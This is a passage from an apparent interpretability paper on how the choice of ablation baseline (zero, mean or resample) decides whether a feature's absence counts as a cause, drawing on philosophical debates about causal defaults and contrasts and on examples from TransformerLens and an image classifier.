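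A last experiment shows a practical cost of overlooking absences. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a colorful patch beside it and no malignant one did. On pictures without patches, it got 99% of malignant lesions right but only 4% of benign ones, because it had learned to call any lesion without a patch malignant. A standard correction penalizes the network for using the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign. Hesse and colleagues also penalized it for using the patch as evidence against a lesion being malignant. The table gives accuracy averaged over five training runs:

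| Training | No patches, both kinds of lesion | Patches beside malignant lesions only, both kinds | Malignant lesions with patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51% | 2% | 0% |
| Standard correction | 77% | 41% | 17% |
| Both corrections | 81% | 59% | 43% |

With both corrections, the network reached 81% on pictures without patches, the same as a network trained on unbiased data. Some bias remained, since the network got only 43% of malignant lesions right when they had patches, compared with 88% when they did not. But that 43% was up from 17% with the standard correction alone, which shows that the standard correction had left much of the dependence on missing patches in place.

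### How strongly a missing feature should be present

To turn on an absent feature, we have to decide how active to make it. Turning a feature off doesn't raise this problem in the same way, at least for features that are zero when absent. The problem also doesn't arise under the definition by Hesse and colleagues, because it treats a concept as either present or absent.

In the inhibitor example, setting $f$ to a strength $s$ gives $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(3 - 2s)$. The feature's absence counts as a cause of $z$ being above zero only if $s$ is at least 1.5, which makes $z = 0$. With a smaller $s$, such as $s = 1$, $z$ stays above zero. In the original example, the only natural choice was $s = 2$, because $f$ was always 2 when present.

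Most features are present to different degrees. Suppose instead that $f$ is 0 on half of inputs, 1 on 40% and 2 on 10%. There are at least three reasonable ways to turn it on:

- We could use its average over the inputs where it is present, which is 1.2. Then $z = 0.6$, so the absence isn't a cause.
- We could use its highest value, 2. Then $z = 0$, so the absence is a cause.
- We could draw from the inputs where it is present. Then the absence is a cause in 20% of draws.

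The image experiments have the same problem, with the size of the square as the measure of strength. Hesse and colleagues repeated the VGG19 experiment with three sizes:

| Width of square in pixels | Random square | Least activating square | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.84 | 2.14 | 0.70 |
| 48 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 1.74 |
| 64 | 2.41 | −0.38 | 2.79 |

The difference grows roughly in proportion to the square's area, as we might expect, since the researchers averaged each channel's activation over the whole image. The absence of these patterns therefore raises the activation in every experiment, but it keeps the average activation above zero only for the largest square.

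If we already know what comparison we want to make, we can use a paired input to choose how strongly to activate an absent feature. For example, if we want to know why a model answered a question in English rather than French, we can use the French feature's activation on a French version of the same question. But if we want to know only whether the absence of French mattered, we can't determine from the network how strongly to activate the French feature.

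### The Queen of England and other absent gardeners

If absences can be causes, a model's answer may have far too many causes. Suppose a learned dictionary has 10,000 features and 50 are active on some prompt. The other 9,950 are absent, and many of them might have changed the answer if turned on. A complete list of the absences the answer depended on would be useless as an explanation.

Philosophers illustrate this difficulty with a gardener and the Queen of England, who both failed to water flowers that then died. If $W$ and $Q$ are 1 when the gardener and the Queen, respectively, water the flowers, and $D$ is 1 when the flowers die, then $D = \lnot(W \lor Q)$. $W$ and $Q$ play the same role in the equation and both are 0, yet only the gardener seems to have caused the death.

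Blanchard and Schaffer (2017), in *Cause without Default*, solve this by limiting what the model includes, which requires no ranking of default and deviant states. They hold that a variable should not have values that we are unwilling to take seriously. We are ready to imagine the gardener watering the flowers, but they write that we "just can't imagine the queen stooping to the job". A good model therefore leaves out $Q$, so only the gardener's omission can be a cause.

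The reference distribution also limits the alternatives. If a feature is zero on every reference input, its mean is zero and every draw is zero. All three methods then leave an absent feature at zero, so its absence can't count as a cause. Leaving an input out of the reference distribution is therefore like ruling out the feature values that only that input would have supplied.

The main difference is that Blanchard and Schaffer's restriction is all or nothing, whereas mean and resample ablation also take account of how often a feature occurs. The following table returns to $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(3 - 2f)$, with $f$ equal to 2 whenever the feature is present and $f = 0$ on the input we want to explain:

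| Share of reference inputs with the feature | $z$ under mean ablation | Draws in which the absence causes $z > 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 90% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 1% | 2.96 | 1% |
| None | 3 | None |

A feature present on 90% of inputs is like a gardener who waters the flowers on most days, and a feature that is never present is like the Queen, who never waters them. Zero ablation gives $z = 3$ in every row, so it counts neither omission as a cause. Setting $f$ to 2 by hand gives $z = 0$ in every row, so it counts both. Only mean and resample ablation distinguish between the two omissions, based on how often the feature is present.

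Frequency often gives a sensible answer to which absences count as causes. In an example of Beebee's, a geranium survives a London winter, but a frost or a hungry koala would have killed it. When we explain its survival, we tend to mention the absence of frost but not the absence of koalas. If we drew alternatives from other London winters, many would include frost and none would include koalas.

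Beebee also considers a definition that restricts alternatives in much the same way. On this definition, the absence of an event caused an outcome only if the event occurs in some possible world reasonably close to ours. She objects that any cutoff for "reasonably close" would be arbitrary, and that the right cutoff in one case might be wrong in another.

The choice of reference inputs faces the same objection. On an English prompt, the absence of a French feature can count as a cause if the reference inputs come from the whole web, but not if they are all in English. Resampling from the whole web avoids a sharp cutoff by giving rare alternatives a small weight instead of none, but that weight still depends on which texts the researcher collected.

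Fischer makes a related objection to Blanchard and Schaffer. To decide which possibilities are serious, we rely on much the same ideas about what is normal that we would use to choose defaults. Someone who believed that watering the flowers was the Queen's job would treat her watering them as a serious possibility and leave the gardener out of the model. An ordinary observer would have a different model, even though both agree about what would happen if either the gardener or the Queen watered the flowers. Fischer thinks that assumptions about normality do less harm if we keep them separate from the model. An analogous precaution for ablation is to report how an output depends on a feature over a range of values before judging which of those values are realistic. In the inhibitor example, a graph of $z$ against $f$ would be the same for every reference distribution.

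Alternatives can also be unrealistic in combination. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* measures how much this matters for input features, using a network that selects households in a US food-assistance program for checks on their benefits. The researchers wrote a causal model of how facts about a household depend on one another. They found a median of 23 minimal causes per decision when they changed inputs only in ways this model allowed, and 50 when they treated inputs as independent. When they treated inputs as independent, 14.9% of the causes were spurious according to the causal model.

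Some of the extra causes were therefore real. However, in separate tests on artificial data, treating inputs as independent recovered only 33% of the correct minimal causes, so ignoring how inputs depend on one another can both add wrong causes and miss correct ones. This evidence concerns inputs, not internal activations, and researchers seldom have a causal model of which combinations of activations are possible. Turning on one absent feature while leaving everything else unchanged could create similar problems.

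Frequency fails most clearly as a guide to the default state when a feature is rare because something has gone wrong. Beebee describes a man who ignores his dog's eye infection, and the dog goes blind. We would still say his neglect caused the blindness even if he had never looked after the dog properly, and a world in which he took it to a vet was therefore no closer to the actual world than one in which a stranger did. People do not think that extreme negligence stops having effects.

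Suppose a feature is meant to detect dangerous requests and make a model refuse them, but it activates on only one dangerous request in a thousand. The model complies with a request it should have refused. If we resample from other dangerous requests, 99.9% of draws leave the feature at zero and have no effect, and the mean is close to zero too. Turning the feature on might make the model refuse, so an engineer would arguably want to know about its absence. If the feature never activated on dangerous requests, ablating it would have no effect under any of the three baselines.

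## Whether a default is discovered or chosen

Mean and resample ablation both depend on which inputs the researcher collects. Zero ablation doesn't, but the network alone doesn't determine its baseline either. The state that zero refers to depends on how someone writes the network down, and there is usually more than one way to write it.

### Rewriting the same network

Suppose a later neuron receives $wa + c$, where $a$ is an activation, $w$ is a weight and $c$ is the neuron's bias. If we add a constant $k$ to the activation, we can cancel it by subtracting $wk$ from the bias. With $a' = a + k$, the neuron receives

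$$wa' + (c - wk) = wa + wk + c - wk = wa + c.$$

This is the same number as before on every input, so the network computes the same function. But setting $a'$ to zero now means setting $a$ to $-k$.

In the made-up refusal example, the score was $10 + 2a$ and the activation was 3. With $k = 4$, the activation becomes 7 and the formula becomes $2 + 2a'$, so the score is still 16. Zero ablation now lowers the score to 2, an effect of 14 instead of 6. The average activation rises from 2 to 6, so mean ablation still gives a score of 14. The possible draws for resample ablation rise from 0, 1, 2 and 5 to 4, 5, 6 and 9, and still give scores of 10, 12, 14 and 20.

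Researchers make changes like this in practice. In GPT-2, each attention head adds a constant, its value bias, to every value vector it reads. The attention weights $\alpha_j$ add up to 1, so if $v_j$ are the value vectors without the bias $\beta$, the head's weighted average is

$$\sum_j \alpha_j (v_j + \beta) = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j + \beta.$$

The bias therefore adds the same amount to the head's output every time. TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research, can move the combined effect of these biases out of the heads and into a single bias for the layer. According to the library's *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, "it doesn't matter which head a bias is associated with", since the layer adds its heads' outputs together.

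The bias's location does matter for zero ablation, which removes the bias only if it is still in the head. TransformerLens used to move it out by default, but the new way of loading models in version 3 leaves the original weights unchanged. Zeroing the same head in GPT-2 can therefore remove different things in the two versions. We could also move the 100 that Nanda's imaginary head adds on every input into the layer's bias. The head would then always output zero, and zeroing it would do nothing.

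The measured output can also depend on how we write the network. Adding the same amount to every token's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* describes an option that makes the logits average to zero. If an ablation raises every logit by 5, the feature's measured effect on any single logit is −5 without this option and 0 with it. The difference between two logits is the same either way, which is a reason to measure that instead.

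### Which baselines keep their meaning

Now let $a$ be a whole activation vector. We replace it with $a' = \phi(a)$, where $\phi$ is one-to-one, and have the next layer undo $\phi$ first. A baseline $b'$ in the new description represents the same state as $b$ in the old one exactly when $b' = \phi(b)$.

Zero passes this test for every invertible linear change $a' = Ma$, because $M0 = 0$. It fails if we also add a nonzero constant vector $k$, since setting $Ma + k$ to zero sets $a$ to $-M^{-1}k$. The mean passes in both cases, because

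$$\mathbb{E}[Ma + k] = M\,\mathbb{E}[a] + k.$$

The mean can fail when $\phi$ is nonlinear. Suppose we record the cube of the refusal feature's activation. The possible values 0, 1, 2 and 5 become 0, 1, 8 and 125, which average 33.5. This corresponds to an original activation of about 3.22, rather than the original mean of 2. Mean ablation would then raise the score from 16 to about 16.4, so the feature would seem to suppress the refusal slightly.

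Resampling passes for any one-to-one $\phi$. The researcher inserts $\phi(A(x'))$ and the next layer undoes $\phi$, which gives $A(x')$, the same value that resampling would insert in the original network.

| Change to the whole vector | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invertible linear, $Ma$ | Same state | Same state | Same state |
| Affine, $Ma + k$ | Different state | Same state | Same state |
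| Any one-to-one recoding | Can differ | Can differ | Same state |

The optimal constant passes in every case too, because it depends only on how much damage each state does. In practice, the mean's failure under cubing matters less than zero's failure when we add a constant, because a network can often absorb linear changes and constants into its existing weights and biases, while cubing needs an extra step that ordinary networks don't have.

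Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, ran this test on inputs, using Integrated Gradients and similar methods. They trained a network to recognize handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then made a second network for pixel values from −1 to 0 by correcting the biases in the first layer. The two networks gave identical answers, but Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero explained those answers differently. The explanations were identical when the baseline was a black image, defined by the lowest pixel value in each network's data.

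The black image failed as a default when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered pattern to the images, rather than adding the same number to every pixel, and the pattern appeared in the explanation. The black image uses one value for every pixel, so it can't adjust to a shift that varies from pixel to pixel, whereas a separate average for each pixel would. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used a single average for every unit in a language model. That average comes from data, but it has the same weakness as the black image.

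### One coordinate at a time

These results apply only when the researcher replaces the whole vector. To ablate a single coordinate, the researcher has to hold the others fixed, and those others depend on the basis, the set of directions we use to describe the vector.

Suppose a layer has two activations, $a_1 = 3$ and $a_2 = 1$, and the output is $y = a_1 + a_2 = 4$. We can describe the same layer with $u_1 = a_1$ and $u_2 = a_1 + a_2$, so that $u_1 = 3$, $u_2 = 4$ and $y = u_2$. The first coordinate is the same number in both descriptions on every input. If its average is 2 and a draw from another input gives 5, ablating it has these results:

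| Baseline | New value of first coordinate | $y$ with $a_2$ held at 1 | $y$ with $u_2$ held at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Mean | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Resample | 5 | 6 | 4 |

Under all three baselines, the first coordinate affects the output in the first description but not in the second. In the second, lowering $u_1$ while holding $u_2$ fixed means raising $a_2$ by the same amount, which cancels the change.

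The coordinates inside an attention head have this problem. The head uses one matrix, $W_V$, to compute its value vectors and another, $W_O$, to turn their weighted average into its output. Apart from the biases, only the product of the two matrices affects the output, and for any invertible $M$,

$$(W_V M)(M^{-1} W_O) = W_V W_O.$$

TransformerLens can replace an attention head's value and output matrices with another pair that has the same product. Many equivalent pairs exist, so when Pochinkov and colleagues ablated individual neurons inside Mistral's heads, their results depended partly on which pair training had produced.

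In an MLP block, there is a stronger reason to treat neurons as the right coordinates than learned features, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, cite experiments by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a large sparse autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. A researcher who chooses a dictionary size may therefore also be choosing what to hold fixed during ablation.

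Philosophers who use structural equations face a similar choice, which Nappo (2016) calls "the problem of the variables" in *Causal Models and Default*. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a window at the same moment. Halpern and Pearl's definition counts both throws as causes, but if we leave Billy's throw out of the model, it can't count as one. Defenders of the definition accept that what counts as a cause depends on the model, just as the effect of ablating a feature depends on the basis.

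### What invariance leaves open

A value of zero is thus a poor reason to call a state "off", just as a temperature of 0 °C does not mean there is no heat.

Some arguments for zero ablation don't depend on the number zero itself. If we add 4 to a ReLU neuron's output and adjust the next layer to compensate, the neuron outputs 4 where it used to output zero, but this is still the state in which it doesn't respond to small changes in its input. A researcher can discover that state by studying the neuron, whatever number we give it. This argument for zero is about what the neuron does, and it has to be made separately for each kind of activation.

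Invariance also doesn't determine which reference distribution to use. The French feature averaged 0.08 on general web text and 8 on French text. Each average refers to the same state after any affine change, but the two lead to opposite conclusions about whether the feature matters on a French prompt.

A baseline can be invariant without being sensible. For example, we could always replace an activation with its value on the prompt "Happy birthday". This baseline is invariant under every one-to-one recoding, but nobody would think it represents the feature's absence.

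### Defaults as a free parameter

Blanchard and Schaffer object to this kind of freedom in theories of causation. In a passage that Fischer quotes, they write that defaults "come close to a free parameter" in an otherwise precise formalism, which lets theorists get whatever result they want. They also think that defaults are unclear, because "normal" covers several standards that can conflict, and that defaults build a bias into the theory. On their view, people who blame a rule-breaker more than a rule-follower are letting their feelings about the rule distort their use of a concept of causation that doesn't include rules.

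In ablation, the baseline is literally a free parameter. In the refusal example, the effect of replacing the activation with $b$ is

$$E_b = 16 - (10 + 2b) = 6 - 2b,$$

which can be any number at all. Even the standard baselines gave both positive and negative effects. A researcher who chose among them after seeing the results could make the feature look like a cause of the refusal or an obstacle to it.

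The other two criticisms also apply. Different senses of "normal" give different activations, and a researcher who expected the French feature to matter might unintentionally collect reference texts that contain little French.

Fischer replies that Blanchard and Schaffer's alternative, which leaves the Queen out of the model, relies on equally unclear ideas about what is normal. Fischer concedes that a theory may not need defaults to handle pairs of stories with the same equations. The case for defaults is that they help people who disagree about a cause find out what they disagree about. If someone leaves a variable out of a model, we can't tell whether they think changing it would make no difference or that the change isn't worth considering.

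Fischer's example is a dispute about rescue missions in the Mediterranean. Frontex, the European border agency, argued that rescue ships near Libya had encouraged more dangerous crossings, and linked this to a rise in deaths between 2015 and 2016. The research group Forensic Oceanography replied that other things had made the crossings more dangerous, including a lack of seaworthy boats and the involvement of Libyan militias. That disagreement is about facts, but the group also treated rescue at sea as normal, while Frontex treated it as something new. If both sides put all the variables in one model and stated their defaults separately, readers could distinguish the disagreement about facts from the disagreement about defaults.

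The measurements can also be separated from the choice of default for the French feature. Suppose one researcher replaces the feature's activation with its average over web text and finds a large effect, while another uses its average over French text and finds none. If each runs the other's test, they will agree on the results and disagree only about which comparison matters. If the second researcher had just left the feature off a list of candidates, nobody could tell whether it had failed a test or had never been tested.

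Fischer's reply works even better for networks than for the Mediterranean. Researchers can't repeat 2016 without the rescue ships, but they can rerun a prompt with any activation and so settle the factual part of the disagreement completely.

Fischer gives us a good reason to report the baseline, but no reason to choose one baseline over another, since stating a default openly doesn't make it correct. Nappo argues that even explicit rankings of normality have counterexamples, and that they sometimes predict conflicting intuitions where people's judgments are firm.

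### This value rather than that one

Another response is to stop looking for a default. Schaffer argues that causal claims need contrasts but not defaults. He defended this view in 2005 and lists Maslen (2004) among others who hold a version of it. A theory of defaults gives each variable one normal state to use in every claim about it, whereas a contrast belongs to a single claim, so it can change with the question.

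Schaffer cites an argument by the philosopher James Woodward that closely fits ablation, which is a form of manipulation. Manipulating a cause means changing it from one state to a specific other state, and the effect can depend on which other state is chosen. A claim about what a manipulation would do must therefore specify that state.

On this view, the results in the refusal example never conflicted:

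- The activation's being 3 rather than 0 caused the model to refuse rather than comply.
- Its being 3 rather than 2 did not cause the model to refuse rather than comply.
- Its being 3 rather than 2 did cause the score to be 16 rather than 14.

All three claims are true. The last two have the same baseline and differ only in the contrast used for the effect, so a full claim must also specify the contrast.

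Resampling needs a set of alternatives, which Schaffer's 2005 definition, quoted by Weber and De Bal, allows. But *Causation and contrast classes* (2008) argues that a causal claim with several alternatives is well defined only if all of them would have made the relevant difference or none would. Here the model refuses at an activation of 3, and it would comply at 0 or 1 but still refuse at 2 or 5, so there is no answer to whether the activation's being 3 rather than one of these four values caused the refusal. We can say that half of the draws remove the refusal, or we can divide the set and say that 3 rather than 0 or 1 caused it, while 3 rather than 2 or 5 did not.

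Two researchers who state their contrasts needn't contradict each other when they use different baselines, but they still need a way to choose a baseline. In an example from the lecture slides *Contrastive Causation* (2015), a speaker eats a full English breakfast and then gives a talk. The breakfast didn't cause the talk in any ordinary sense, but if the alternative was poisoned porridge, the speaker gave the talk because they ate the breakfast instead. The slides conclude that in most cases we also need an account of which contrasts are admissible, and that this has to come from the context. Similarly, setting the refusal feature to −1,000 would make the model comply, so it is true but almost uninformative to say that the model refused because the feature was 3 rather than −1,000.

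Schaffer admits not knowing exactly how the context supplies the contrasts. Suppose a king has eaten soup and died, and people wonder whether there is any connection. They take both events for granted, so we can't tell from their question what the king might have eaten instead. "Does this feature matter for refusal?" leaves the alternative open in the same way. "Why did the model answer in English rather than French?" is easier because it names the alternative, so the researcher can compare the prompt with one that would have produced a French answer.

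The slides also describe parallel contrasts that people judge differently. An assassin makes someone die sooner rather than later, and we say the assassin caused the death. A doctor who induces labor makes a child be born sooner rather than later, but we don't usually say the doctor caused the birth. Contrasts therefore don't capture everything people mean by "cause". This is less of a problem for ablation, because a researcher can report the comparison without using the word.

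But a researcher who claims that a feature was "active rather than absent" still has to say which activation counts as absent. For a sparse feature that is zero on most inputs, good evidence supports zero. For the direction on which true statements are at 4 and false ones at −4, it would be better to say "4 rather than −4" and not mention absence. The contrastive view therefore settles the dispute about defaults only for claims that don't mention absence, and it requires the researcher to state the default for those that do.

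### Disclosing the baseline

Two position papers from 2026 argue that interpretability researchers should be more explicit about causal claims. Lin and Liu borrow from economics the practice of stating the assumptions under which evidence would support a causal conclusion. They want interpretability researchers to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test or challenge them, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were false.

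Their evidence that papers don't already do this is suggestive but limited. They chose ten papers and found that none had a section devoted to these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Two other people then assessed 30 papers and also found no such section. But the assessors saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could easily have missed a section in the body of a paper. They also agreed on how well a paper disclosed its assumptions only 57% of the time.

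Lin and Liu list common assumptions for each method, for example that replacing an activation doesn't switch on a dormant pathway, or that ablation removes everything the model represents about a concept. Their lists don't include the choice of baseline, so a researcher could report every assumption on them without stating the baseline. Joshi and colleagues come closer to covering it, because they ask researchers to specify the quantity they want to know and the kind of intervention that would reveal it. They also describe ablation as evidence of an effect "for the chosen ablation".

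When a researcher reports $E_b(x)$, the baseline $b$ is part of the quantity, which the researcher can compute exactly. The baseline becomes an assumption when the researcher describes the result as what the model would have done without the feature, because that description is true only if $b$ is the value the feature would have had. The obvious way to carry out the test Lin and Liu request is to repeat the ablation with another baseline and see whether the conclusion changes.

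Researchers can often disclose more than this for a single output. In the refusal example, the model complies whenever the activation is 1.5 or less, and half of the reference requests have activations that low. If we add 4 to the activation and correct the bias, the threshold becomes 5.5, but the share is still half. A reader who knows the threshold, the coordinates and the reference requests can work out the result for zero, the mean or any other value that seems to represent absence better.
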